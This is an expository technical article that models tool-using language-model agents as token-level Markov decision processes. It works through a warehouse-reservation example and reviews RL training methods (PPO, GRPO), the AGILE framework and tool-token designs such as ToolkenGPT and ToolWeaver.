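# Modelling a tool-using language-model agent as a token-level Markov decision process: what the framing gains and what it hides

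## Language models, tools and Markov decision processes

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks by running a language model in a loop with other software. The model generates text, some of which is requests to do things such as search the web, run code or change a database record. The software acts on each request and returns the result to the model as more text. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. It originated in operations research in the 1950s and is now the standard framework of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward.

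Language models and Markov decision processes came together when developers began to train the models by reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use to 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT to give answers that people preferred. Anyone who trains an agent this way has to define its actions, its states and what determines the next state. One common formulation treats each generated token as an action, the text so far plus any stored memory as the state, and the software that runs the agent's tool requests as the source of the next state. This formulation represents some facts about an agent exactly, obscures others and omits a few.

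### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of one. Its vocabulary is the fixed, finite set of tokens it can generate. The context is the token sequence the model receives when it has to produce the next token. From the context the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

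$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which makes the distribution sharper when low and flatter when high. The software draws one token at random from this next-token distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026).

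*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with the context "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words. The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1, the formula gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The probability of "cat" rises to 0.86 at temperature 0.5 (the paper prints 0.90, an arithmetic slip) and falls to 0.50 at temperature 2. A real model applies the same step to a far larger vocabulary, and repeats it hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

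### The agent loop

Tools let a model's text have effects outside the context. A tool call is a stretch of generated tokens that names a function and its arguments and causes that function to run. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the prompt, detects calls in the output, runs them and manages the context. Lambert stresses in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* that "the model's only power is emitting tokens." The model receives the list of available functions only as text at the start of the context, and training has made it likely to generate calls in the matching format.

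Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles the prompt and runs the model on it. The model outputs either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message, and control then returns to the user. The prompt grows with every pass, and an agent making hundreds of calls can exhaust the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for input and output together.

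Here, a turn is everything the model generates between two inputs from outside, so a tool result ends one turn and starts another. Usage varies, and Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the final reply as one turn, including any tool calls in between.

### The warehouse agent

One small example is enough to show most of what matters. An agent works for a warehouse and has two tools. The function `stock(item)` returns the number of free units of an item and changes nothing. The function `reserve(item, quantity)` sets units aside for the customer, lowers the number of free units accordingly, and returns a confirmation, or an error if too few are free. The instruction is to reserve two of item 7 if at least five are left. A successful run goes like this:

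1. The harness fills the context with a description of the two tools and the instruction.
2. The model generates the call `stock(7)`. The harness runs it against the warehouse database, which has eight free units, and appends the result `8` to the context.
3. With that number now in its context, the model generates `reserve(7, 2)`. The harness runs the call, the database goes from eight free units to six, and a confirmation, `reserved 2`, enters the context.
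4. The model generates a final answer, that two units of item 7 are now on reserve, followed by the end token.

A complete run like this, from first prompt to end, is called a rollout. This one has two tool calls and three turns, but according to Lambert, a single rollout could span thousands of tool calls in the training of Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026.

Success needs a definition that a program can check. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) summarises the usual set-up, in which a verifier inspects either the final state of the environment or the whole run and returns a single number. For the warehouse, let the verifier read the database and its log after the run. It returns 1 if there is exactly one new reservation, for two units of item 7, and at least five units were free when it went through. It also returns 1 if fewer than five were free throughout the run and the agent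 reserved nothing. Otherwise it returns 0. This verifier does not check how the agent reached the result, so an agent that reserves without ever calling `stock` scores 1 whenever at least five units are free. Only a verifier that reads the whole run could distinguish it from an agent that checks the stock first.

### The Markov decision process

An MDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. For simplicity, an action here is an entire tool call or final answer, but the same definitions apply when each token is an action.

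- $S$ is the set of states. A state of the warehouse agent is the context so far together with the contents of the database.
- $A$ is the set of actions. It includes `stock(7)`, `reserve(7, 2)` and the final answer, but also every wrong call the model might generate, such as `reserve(2, 7)`.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. With eight units free, `reserve(7, 2)` almost always leads to a state with six free and a confirmation in the context, and occasionally, when another customer gets there first, to one with fewer.
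- $R(s, a)$ is the reward for an action. Here it is 0 for each tool call and the verifier's 1 or 0 for the final answer.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. A value below 1 would make a quick reservation worth more than a slow one.

"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Whether this condition holds depends on what the state includes. If the warehouse agent's state were just the latest tool result, the condition would fail, because the effect of a second `reserve(7, 2)` depends on how many units are free, and the confirmation of the first does not give that number. If the state includes the full context and the database, the condition holds, at least as long as other customers' orders follow no pattern of their own.

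A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. For an agent, the policy is the language model's next-token distribution, and the probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If `reserve(7, 2)` took five tokens and each had probability 0.98, the call would have probability of about 0.90.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, each discounted by its distance in time:

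$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The successful run above has three actions and one reward at the end, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ its return from the first call is 0.81. With $\gamma = 1$, which Yang and colleagues say is the common choice for language models, the return is 1 from every step.

Three further quantities compare situations and choices by the return one can expect from them under the current policy. The value of a state is $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. The action value is $Q(s, a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$, the expected return if the next action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. The advantage is the difference, $A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the average from the same state. (The literature uses the letter $A$ for both the action set and the advantage.)

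Suppose the warehouse agent has just received the result `8`, with $\gamma = 1$. In this invented example, the policy generates `reserve(7, 2)` with probability 0.8, and the run then succeeds 95% of the time. Its other possible outputs, such as a wrong quantity or a needless second stock check, lead to success 20% of the time on average. The value of the state is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80. The correct call has an action value of 0.95 and an advantage of +0.15, while the alternatives have an average advantage of −0.60. The correct call's advantage is small because the policy already makes that call most of the time.

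### Partial observation

The definitions above put the warehouse database into the state, but the model receives only tool results. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case. It extends an MDP with a set of observations and a rule that links them to states. The decision maker has to act on the observations received so far, without access to the state. Suppose another customer takes four units just after the stock call. The context still contains the number 8, but the shelf now holds four. The call `reserve(7, 2)` is sensible given everything the model has received, but it now violates the instruction.

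*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) models agents as POMDPs and contrasts them with the earlier practice of training a model on single answers. It describes that practice as a one-step MDP, in which the prompt is the only state before the end and the whole response is one action. Yang and colleagues describe generating an answer as an MDP with many steps. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition only appends that token, so all the randomness is in the policy. The two descriptions are compatible, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats both notations as valid. The modeller can choose the number of steps, but whether there is hidden state depends on what is being modelled. A warehouse with other customers has hidden state, while plain text generation has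 none because the tokens are the whole state.

### Policy gradients, PPO and GRPO

Training changes the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to raise the expected return $J(\theta)$. Policy-gradient methods do this by following an estimate of

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where the expectation runs over rollouts of the current policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning Motivation & Math*, reads the formula as the answer to two questions. The gradient of the log-probability gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make an action more likely, and the factor in front gives how good the action was. A positive advantage makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less so. In the warehouse, the +0.15 would nudge `reserve(7, 2)` upwards.

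The true advantages are unknown, so a trainer has to estimate them, usually by subtracting a baseline from the return a rollout achieved. The baseline is an estimate of the policy's average return. The two most widely used algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO. PPO usually trains a value function $V(s)$ alongside the policy and uses its predictions as the baseline. It also clips the objective, which removes any further gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (say, 20%) from its old value in the direction the advantage favours.

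Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the learned value function, which is typically another model about as large as the policy. It samples several outputs for the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each output's advantage is its reward minus this baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the output gets that same advantage.

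Four rollouts of the warehouse task, three of them successful, have an average reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. If all four succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the average, so the group's rewards contribute nothing to the update. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a version for agents that applies a rollout's advantage equally to all its steps. If a successful rollout included a pointless third call, that call would therefore be reinforced with the same +0.58 advantage as the reservation.

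## The model in full: every token an action, the executor as the transition

So far, the warehouse example has treated a whole tool call as one action. In the token-level model, each sampled token is an action, so `reserve(7, 2)` becomes a series of actions. The transition includes everything that happens between sampling one token and the next, from appending the token to changing a database.

### Text generation without tools

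Yang and colleagues give the following MDP for plain text, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token generated at step $t$.

| Part of the MDP | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, the prompt and the tokens so far |
| Action | the next token $y_t$, which can be any token in the vocabulary |
| Transition | $s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, \dots, y_t)$, with probability 1 |
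| Reward | 0 at every step except the last, then one number for the finished text |
| Discount factor | usually 1 |
| Episode | from the first generated token to the end token or the maximum length |

An MDP needs a fixed set of states, but texts vary in length. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a fixed-size window. Each state fills the window with tokens followed by blanks, and each action replaces the first blank with a token. In a five-place window, the state after "the quick brown" is those three tokens and two blanks, and the action "fox" leads with certainty to a state with four tokens and one blank.

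This makes the set of states finite but enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000 tokens allow about $10^{4699}$ states. That is too many to store a value for each, so the policy and any value function have to be neural networks that generalise from the few states visited during training.

Because appending is certain, the text is a complete record of the run. Anyone who has the prompt and the first twenty tokens can put the process back into exactly that state and draw a different twenty-first token. A whole response, like a tool call, has the product of its token probabilities as its own probability:

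$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The token-level model has uses outside training as well, since it gives every possible next token an action value. Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Collab*, use an estimate of that value to decide, at each token, which of several existing models should supply the next one. For a single model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best way to pursue a reward without straying far from the model's usual output has a closed form:

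$$\pi^*(z \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s, z)/\alpha}$$

Here $z$ is a candidate token and $\alpha$ sets how close the new probabilities stay to the original model's. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their action values are 0.2 and 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The new probabilities are then 0.27 and 0.73. $Q^*$ is unknown and has to be estimated, so the method depends on how good the estimate is.

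### Adding tools, memory and an executor

An agent's actions are the same as a text generator's. Cheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, keep the vocabulary as the action set and change the rest. Their state is the prompt followed by a series of turns, each with the tokens the model generated and the feedback that came back. Their transition has two branches:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} P_E(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) & \text{if } a_t \text{ triggers a tool} \\ P_G(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

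$P_G$ is the appending rule from plain text, and $P_E$ is the distribution that the tools and the outside world produce. The paper's summary of the differences calls an agent's transitions stochastic, but the formula is more informative because it confines the randomness to the few tokens that trigger an external action.

An earlier paper, *AGILE* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2024), has the fuller version of the model. It describes agents built at ByteDance that answer questions, for example from customers of an online shop. Each agent has a language model, a memory, a set of tools and an executor. The state is the pair of context and memory, and the executor carries out the transition. After every token, the language model passes control to the executor, which applies fixed logic to produce the next state and then returns control for the next token.

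The executor first appends each new token to the context, then runs a function if the token matches a registered function name. The customer-service agent has nine such functions. `GetQuestion` asks the user for a question and appends it to the context, and `SubmitAnswer` sends an answer back. `RetrieveMemory` copies relevant entries from memory into the context, and `UpdateMemory` writes part of the context into memory. `SearchProduct` queries a product database, `SeekAdvice` asks a human expert, and `ClearContext` deletes everything in the context except a start marker. `Reflection` and `PredictAnswer` return control immediately without doing anything, and their names serve as headings for the text the model generates next.

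In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether a camera case suits macro photography. The agent searches its memory, finds too little, and asks the expert, who replies that the case has no tripod attachment. The model then generates a broader lesson, that cases without a tripod mount are unsuitable where stability matters, and the agent stores it. Several questions later, another user asks about a remote shutter, and the agent retrieves the lesson and answers without asking the expert.

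The designer partly decides where the policy ends and the executor begins. Feng and colleagues describe `SearchProduct` as a function that uses the language model to write a database query and then runs it. On that description, the model generates the query inside a transition, even though the query is as much its output as any answer. If the function instead waited for the model to write a query, as `PredictAnswer` waits for an answer, the same tokens would be actions.

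Feng and colleagues write the executor as a function $S \times A \to S$, which gives exactly one next state for each state and token. This is right for appending and for memory, but it cannot be literally right for `GetQuestion`. The executor's logic is fixed in advance, but neither the context nor the memory determines what the next customer will type. The two-branch formula of Cheng and colleagues makes explicit this dependence on outside input, which the function notation hides.

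### The executor's rule, case by case

In *AGILE* a function runs as soon as its name appears. In the warehouse the executor has to wait, because the model also generates the arguments. Write $c$ for the context, $m$ for the memory, $a$ for the new token and $c \cdot a$ for the context with the token appended. The rule for an agent of this kind is then:

$$(c, m) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} \begin{cases} (c \cdot a,\; m) & \text{if } a \text{ is an ordinary token} \\ (c \cdot a,\; m), \text{ with a call now open} & \text{if } a \text{ is a function name} \\ (c \cdot a \cdot o,\; m) & \text{if } a \text{ completes a tool call with result } o \\ (c \cdot a \cdot o,\; m') & \text{if } a \text{ completes a call to a memory function} \\ \text{stop} & \text{if } a \text{ is the end token} \end{cases}$$

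A function that writes to memory changes $m$ to $m'$ and may return a short confirmation as $o$. A function that reads from memory returns the stored entry and leaves $m$ unchanged. If a call fails, $o$ is an error message. In *AGILE*, for example, the executor appends the error to the context when a database query fails to run.

The state needs no extra variable to mark an open call, because the context already shows whether a call is unfinished. A token's effect can therefore depend on the tokens before it. A closing bracket after `reserve(7, 2` sets two units aside, but in the final answer it is only punctuation. *AGILE* avoids this dependence by giving each function a single-token name, and some other models have dedicated tokens for tool calls.

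Real executors also stop a run for reasons other than the end token. Cheng and colleagues list completed tasks, errors and preset limits. A token limit fits the rule as long as the context only grows, because the context's length then gives the count. If an executor can clear the context, the state must store the count separately. Otherwise, two runs could have the same state even though one is about to hit the limit.

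The software in *Agent-R1* follows the rule closely. One routine scans the generated token IDs for the trigger of a call, another extracts the function name and arguments, and a third turns the raw result into text for the context. The tool only runs the call and returns the result. A separate module, the tool environment, uses that result to determine the next state and the reward. This module processes a whole stretch of generated text at a time, whereas the formal executor acts after every token. Both produce the same states, because between triggers the executor only appends tokens.

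### The warehouse run, token by token

The table below applies the rule to the successful warehouse run. $C_0$ is the starting context, which contains the tool descriptions and the instruction. The division into tokens is invented but realistic. The memory is empty throughout, so the table shows only the context.

| Step | State before | Token | What the executor does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
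| 1 | $C_0$ | `stock(` | appends it; a call is now open | $C_0$ `stock(` |
| 2 | $C_0$ `stock(` | `7` | appends it | $C_0$ `stock(7` |
| 3 | $C_0$ `stock(7` | `)` | appends it, runs the query, appends the result `8` | $C_1$ = $C_0$ `stock(7)` `8` |
| 4 | $C_1$ | `reserve(` | appends it; a call is now open | $C_1$ `reserve(` |
| 5 | $C_1$ `reserve(` | `7` | appends it | $C_1$ `reserve(7` |
| 6 | $C_1$ `reserve(7` | `,` | appends it | $C_1$ `reserve(7,` |
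| 7 | $C_1$ `reserve(7,` | `2` | appends it | $C_1$ `reserve(7, 2` |
| 8 | $C_1$ `reserve(7, 2` | `)` | appends it, reserves two units, appends `reserved 2` | $C_2$ = $C_1$ `reserve(7, 2)` `reserved 2` |
| 9–18 | $C_2$ and the answer so far | the ten tokens of "Two units of item 7 are now on reserve." | appends each in turn | $C_2$ and the full answer |
| 19 | $C_2$ and the full answer | end token | stops the run | none; the verifier returns 1 |

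Of the run's 19 actions, 17 have only one possible outcome. The outcomes of the other two, the closing brackets at steps 3 and 8, depend on the world. At step 3 the result could have been any number, and at step 8 it could have been an error if another customer had just emptied the shelf. The change to the database at step 8 appears in the context only as the words `reserved 2`. *ProgAgent* (2026) represents such facts separately by splitting the state into an environment part, which tool calls may modify, and an interaction part.

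The result `8` and the confirmation also add tokens to the context that the model never generated. These are part of the state, but they are not actions. The probability of the run therefore has two kinds of factor:

$$p(\text{run}) = \prod_{t=1}^{19} \pi(a_t \mid c_t) \;\times\; \prod_{j=1}^{2} P(o_j \mid \text{call}_j, \text{world})$$

If each of the 19 tokens had probability 0.98, the first product would be 0.68. If there were also a 95% chance that the warehouse returned these two results, the whole run would have a probability of about 0.65. Training can raise the first product, but the second depends on the warehouse and its other customers. For a given call and warehouse state, changing the language model's parameters does not change the probability of a given result.

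At this level of detail, a wrong decision can also have an exact position. An agent that orders three units instead of two diverges from the successful run at step 7, and the context, the call and the database are all still correct when it chooses the quantity. The error takes effect one step later, when a separate action, the bracket, triggers the reservation.

### Memory in the state, context in the policy

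The formula for the run uses $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which depends on the context $c_t$ but not on the memory. In *AGILE* the memory is part of the state, but the language model receives only the context. Suppose an earlier run of the warehouse agent left a note in memory that the stock figure for item 7 includes damaged units. The model's probabilities for the next token are the same with or without that note until a memory function copies it into the context. But the two states may differ a good deal in value, because in the state with the note, the eight units on the shelf may not all be fit to sell.

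The standard theory of finite MDPs guarantees that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but part of that state may not be enough. Under the definitions used here, an agent whose policy reads only the context faces a partially observable problem, even if the outside world is completely predictable. Feng and colleagues call their model an MDP, which is accurate for the executor because it has access to both context and memory. The language model has access only to the context, so part of its problem is deciding when to retrieve something from memory.

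In their implementation, the model's view can be narrow. For product questions, `RetrieveMemory` returns only the closest matches to the current question, which are one earlier question with its answer and one piece of general knowledge. When the authors ran GPT-4 in the same framework, they added status lines to its prompt giving the number of similar notes in memory, the number of similar past questions and the current round. These counts matter for deciding whether asking for more advice is worthwhile, and the model could not have seen them otherwise.

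Wolfe, in *Agentic RL*, instead treats memory as part of the environment. Memory persists between steps, and the agent reaches it through tool calls. The executor's rule then needs no separate case for memory functions. The agent behaves the same way under either description, but Wolfe's makes it clearer that the model has to make a tool call to retrieve what it stored.

### Asking an expert, and runs of millions of tokens

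*AGILE* gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and subtracts a fixed penalty $c$ (here a number, not the context) when the agent asks the expert. If the expert is always right, asking earns $1 - c$, while answering alone earns $p$ on average, where $p$ is the agent's probability of being right. For a single question, the agent should therefore ask when $p$ is below $1 - c$. With $c = 0.3$, the value in most of the experiments, it should ask whenever it is less than 70% likely to be right on its own.

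Advice can also help later, because the agent may store it. In one run on questions about camera cases, where each session handles one question, the agent asked the expert in session 313. It stored a general point about backpack straps and used it to answer questions about three other products in sessions 721, 1265 and 1364. Ideally, training would credit the decision to ask in session 313 with part of those later rewards.

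A run of that length can reach millions of tokens, too many to train on as one sequence. Because the agent clears its context at the start of each session, Feng and colleagues split the run at those points. The sessions are still not independent, since the memory carries over. Their solution is to adjust the reward. Let $S_i$ be the state at the start of session $i$, $r_i$ the reward earned within the session, and $V_k(S)$ the value of state $S$ under the current policy. The part of the total that session $i$ can influence is $r_i + V_k(S_{i+1})$. The value $V_k(S_i)$ is already settled when the session begins, so subtracting it does not change which behaviour is best. Each session then has the reward

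$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i + V_k(S_{i+1}) - V_k(S_i)$$

and the trainer can treat the sessions as separate episodes. After each round of training the policy is different, so the values need a fresh estimate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent expects 78.0 points from all remaining questions, including the current one. If it answers alone, it earns 0.75 on average and then expects 77.2 from the rest. If it asks, it earns only 0.7, but the new note raises the expectation for the rest to 77.6. Subtracting the original 78.0 from each total gives adjusted rewards of −0.05 for answering alone and +0.30 for asking, so training favours asking despite its lower immediate reward. The calculation depends on the memory being part of the state. If the state were the context alone, clearing the context would make every session start from the same state, and a useful note would add nothing to that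 state's value.

In the experiments, Feng and colleagues replaced the difference in values with a rule of thumb. The bonus is 0 if no similar question comes up later. Otherwise it is 0.1 divided by one plus the number of similar earlier questions already in memory, so a first note on a subject earns 0.1 and a second earns 0.05. The formula does not depend on whether the agent asked for advice, so it can encourage asking only if the trainer applies it just to sessions where the agent asked. A bonus of 0.1 would then raise the threshold from 70% to 80%. The rule is sensible and easy to compute, but the derivation does not cover it, because a bonus chosen by hand can differ from the true change in value.

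### What the *AGILE* agents achieved

Feng and colleagues tested the approach on ProductQA, a set of 88,229 questions and answers about products on Amazon that they built for the purpose. They first trained Vicuna-13b, an open model from 2023, to imitate example runs, then trained it with PPO. The comparison model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Both models are obsolete, so the scores are now useful only as evidence about the parts of the agent. The figures below are for short answers on product groups that were not in the training set. The total score is the accuracy minus $c$ times the share of questions on which the agent asked the expert, with $c = 0.3$.

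| Agent | Asked the expert | Accuracy | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, without the framework | – | 46.4% | – |
| GPT-4 in *AGILE*, prompted | 20.8% | 78.0% | 0.718 |
| Vicuna-13b in *AGILE*, prompted | 17.4% | 17.4% | 0.122 |
| Vicuna-13b, imitation only | 25.6% | 84.3% | 0.766 |
| Vicuna-13b, imitation and PPO | 23.3% | 85.4% | 0.784 |
| The same without memory | 40.7% | 87.6% | 0.754 |
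| The same without the search tool | 49.2% | 86.4% | 0.717 |

The accuracies include answers the agents got from the "human expert", which always supplied the correct answer from the dataset. Assuming the agents got every question with advice right, the trained Vicuna agent was right on about 81% of the questions it handled alone, and the GPT-4 agent on about 72%. The smaller model is still more accurate, but it was trained on this kind of task, while GPT-4 had only a prompt.

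Removing the memory made the agent slightly more accurate but lowered its score, because the agent asked the expert far more often. In this setting, memory mainly helped by reducing those requests. The agent's choice of when to ask also helped. Accuracy fell from 85.4% to 81.2% when it had to make the same number of requests at the start of the run. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams, a similar agent asked on 31.6% of questions and scored 85.2%, against 62.0% for a version that could not ask. Each request corrected about 0.73 errors, compared with about 0.38 if requests had been made at random.

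Reinforcement learning added little in the main experiment. Imitation raised the total score from 0.122 to 0.766, and PPO then raised it to 0.784. The gain from PPO was consistent, averaging 2.6% over three training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3%. PPO helped more when the starting policy asked on only 1.4% of questions, raising that agent's score from 0.745 to 0.798, which is higher than the main agent's. The authors suspect that the simpler starting point left more room for exploration.

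When the penalty for asking for advice was 0.1 instead of 0.3, PPO raised the agent's average reward from 0.748 to 0.914, starting from the same policy. The trained agent asked for advice on 67.1% of questions, compared with 30.6% under the higher penalty, and its accuracy reached 98.1%.

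## How a tool call is built from tokens

An ordinary vocabulary has no token that means "call this tool". Developers either add a new token for each tool, which enlarges the action set, or keep the vocabulary as it is and use a parser to find calls in the generated text.

### A new token for each tool

Hao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ToolkenGPT*, introduced tool tokens, which they call toolkens. A language model computes its scores by multiplying a matrix $W_\nu$, which has one row per token, by a vector $h$ that summarises the context. Hao and colleagues append a second matrix $W_\tau$ with one row per tool, so that words and tools share one softmax:

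$$P(t \mid \text{context}) = \text{softmax}([W_\nu; W_\tau] \cdot h)$$

The warehouse agent would gain two rows, one for `stock` and one for `reserve`. Training adjusts only these rows, so the probabilities of the words stay in the same proportion to one another. If the two tools take 30% of the probability at some step, each word's probability falls to 70% of its previous value.

When the model generates a tool token, the software pauses generation and switches to "tool mode". It puts the text so far into a different prompt, with worked examples of that tool, and the model writes the arguments there in ordinary tokens. The software then runs the tool and inserts the result into the original text. In "the area is 256 square feet", for example, the number replaces a call to a squaring function. The model continues from text that contains the result but not the call, whereas the warehouse executor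 keeps both in the text.

LLaMA-33B with tool tokens correctly answered 73% of one-step questions and 15% of multi-step ones on an arithmetic test with 13 available operations. With ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes its calls as text, it answered 57% and 6%. Adding tool mode to ReAct raised its scores only to 60% and 7%, so most of the advantage came from choosing the right tool at the right moment. On a different test with just four operations, the two methods scored about the same, at 33% and 32%. The prompts had room for only a few examples, a limit that matters much less for current models.

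A new row has no meaning until it is trained. *Re-Initialization Token Learning for Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts each row at the average embedding of the words in the tool's name and penalises it for moving far from there. With LLaMA2-70B, this raised accuracy on word problems with large numbers from 47.9% to 54.2%. On the multi-step arithmetic questions, the method scored 16.2%, below ReAct's 17.6%, but the difference is only about one question on a test of this size.

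An average of several vectors is usually shorter than the vectors being averaged, so *ToolTok* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rescales it to the typical length for the vocabulary. Its new tokens stand for screen actions, such as moving the cursor up by 500 pixels or clicking. On ScreenSpot, a test of finding the right element on a screen, accuracy was 56.4% with random starting values, 68.5% with plain averages and 87.6% with rescaled ones. The original model, which writes click coordinates as text, scored 88.0%. Good starting values therefore only brought the new tokens level with plain text, and further training on harder screens raised their accuracy to 91.8%.

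### Naming thousands of tools

ToolBench, a large collection of web services, contains 46,985 functions. Giving each one its own token would enlarge the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B by 37%. *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead names each tool with a short sequence of code tokens. With $L$ positions and $K$ codes for each position, $L \times K$ new tokens can name up to $K^L$ tools. Two positions with 217 codes each would cover all of ToolBench with 434 new tokens. Tools that have related uses or often appear in the same runs tend to share codes. For example, a weather tool and an air-quality tool might have the same first code and differ in the second.

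Fang and colleagues compare ToolWeaver with ToolGen, which has one token per tool. ToolWeaver completed 52.2% of tasks that combine tools from different categories, and ToolGen completed 36.3%. On tasks within one category, ToolWeaver completed 44.0% and ToolGen 45.1%. They also measured perplexity on ordinary text, where a higher score means worse prediction. The original Llama model scored 6.3, ToolWeaver 25.4 and ToolGen 104.5. Both systems retrain the model itself, so the new tokens may not be the only cause of the higher perplexity.

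*GRAFT* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) keeps one token per tool but uses much smaller libraries of 23 to 612 tools. It trains the tokens to encode which tools can follow which, for example because one takes another's output as input. On a set of multimedia tasks, its 3-billion-parameter model produced exactly the right tool sequence 74.8% of the time, compared with 67.8% for ToolGen. It never invented a tool, because its output could contain only tool tokens. But the model outputs only a list of tool names, and it finishes the list before any tool runs. In the warehouse example, the list would be `stock`, `reserve`, with no item or quantity and no way to make the reservation depend on the stock level.

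### A call as a string

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in many systems, a call is a string of ordinary tokens, as in the warehouse run. Formats differ in how many tokens they add around the arguments. The format in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) has an opening marker, a line with the function's name, a labelled block for each argument and two closing markers.

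The table shows the reservation in three forms. The token boundaries are again invented, and the first row assumes the tool-mode prompt supplies the opening bracket.

| Form of the call | Tokens | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool token | RESERVE, then `7` `,` `2` `)` | 5 |
| Short string | `reserve(` `7` `,` `2` `)` | 5 |
| JSON string | `{"` `name` `":"` `reserve` `","` `arguments` `":{"` `item` `":` `7` `,"` `quantity` `":` `2` `}}` | 15 |

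In each form, the model chooses the tool, the item and the quantity. The remaining tokens are punctuation and labels, which a well-trained model generates with near certainty. A dedicated token therefore saves few real decisions. It mainly makes the choice of tool a single action with a single probability, while a long function name in a string may spread that choice over several tokens.

### Which token is the act

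Suppose the model has just generated `reserve(`. The name makes a reservation more likely, but the database still holds eight free units, its log is unchanged, and another customer would see no difference. The model may go on to write `reserve(7, 2)` or `reserve(2, 7)`, or it may never finish the call. If it generates the end token now, the parser finds no complete call and nothing runs, unless the harness repairs malformed calls.

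Even after the agent has generated `reserve(7, 2`, the call can still change. The next token could be `0`, which would turn an order for two units into one for twenty. Only the closing bracket fixes the quantity, and it also triggers the call if the executor runs calls as soon as they are complete. By then the bracket is often the only likely token, so the action with the external effect involves almost no choice.

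Other executors act on a different token. In *AGILE* it is the function name. The click token in *ToolTok* also takes effect on its own, because earlier tokens have already moved the cursor and the cursor's position is part of the state. Hao and colleagues tested their method on household tasks with tools that formally take no arguments, but the model alternates between verb and object tokens, so FIND becomes an instruction only when the token for "novel" follows it. If a harness waits for the whole reply before it runs anything, the reservation happens only after the end token.

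### Tools as a separate set of actions

Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, build the difference between writing and acting into the definition. The action set of their Tool-Augmented MDP is

$$A = A_{\text{gen}} \cup A_{\text{tool}}$$

where $A_{\text{gen}}$ is the vocabulary and $A_{\text{tool}}$ is the set of tools. There are also three kinds of state: generation states, tool-invocation states and tool-return states. When the agent chooses a tool $\tau$ in a generation state, the system moves to an invocation state. A fixed function $f_\tau$ then leads to a return state that contains the result, and the model resumes generating tokens. Adams and colleagues treat each such detour as a sub-episode and limit how deeply these can nest to a number $D_{\max}$.

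Unlike the plain token model, the Tool-Augmented MDP treats the bracket that triggers the stock reservation as a different action from a bracket in the final answer. Its definition therefore identifies the steps that can affect anything outside the text.

However, it is vague about how the call is built. A tool action has no arguments, so item 7 and the quantity 2 must already be in the state when the agent chooses `reserve`. This fits a string call if the tool action stands for the closing bracket, but not *ToolkenGPT*, where the tool token comes before the arguments. The function $f_\tau$ is also deterministic, which is right for the warehouse only if the invocation state includes the state of the database when the call runs.

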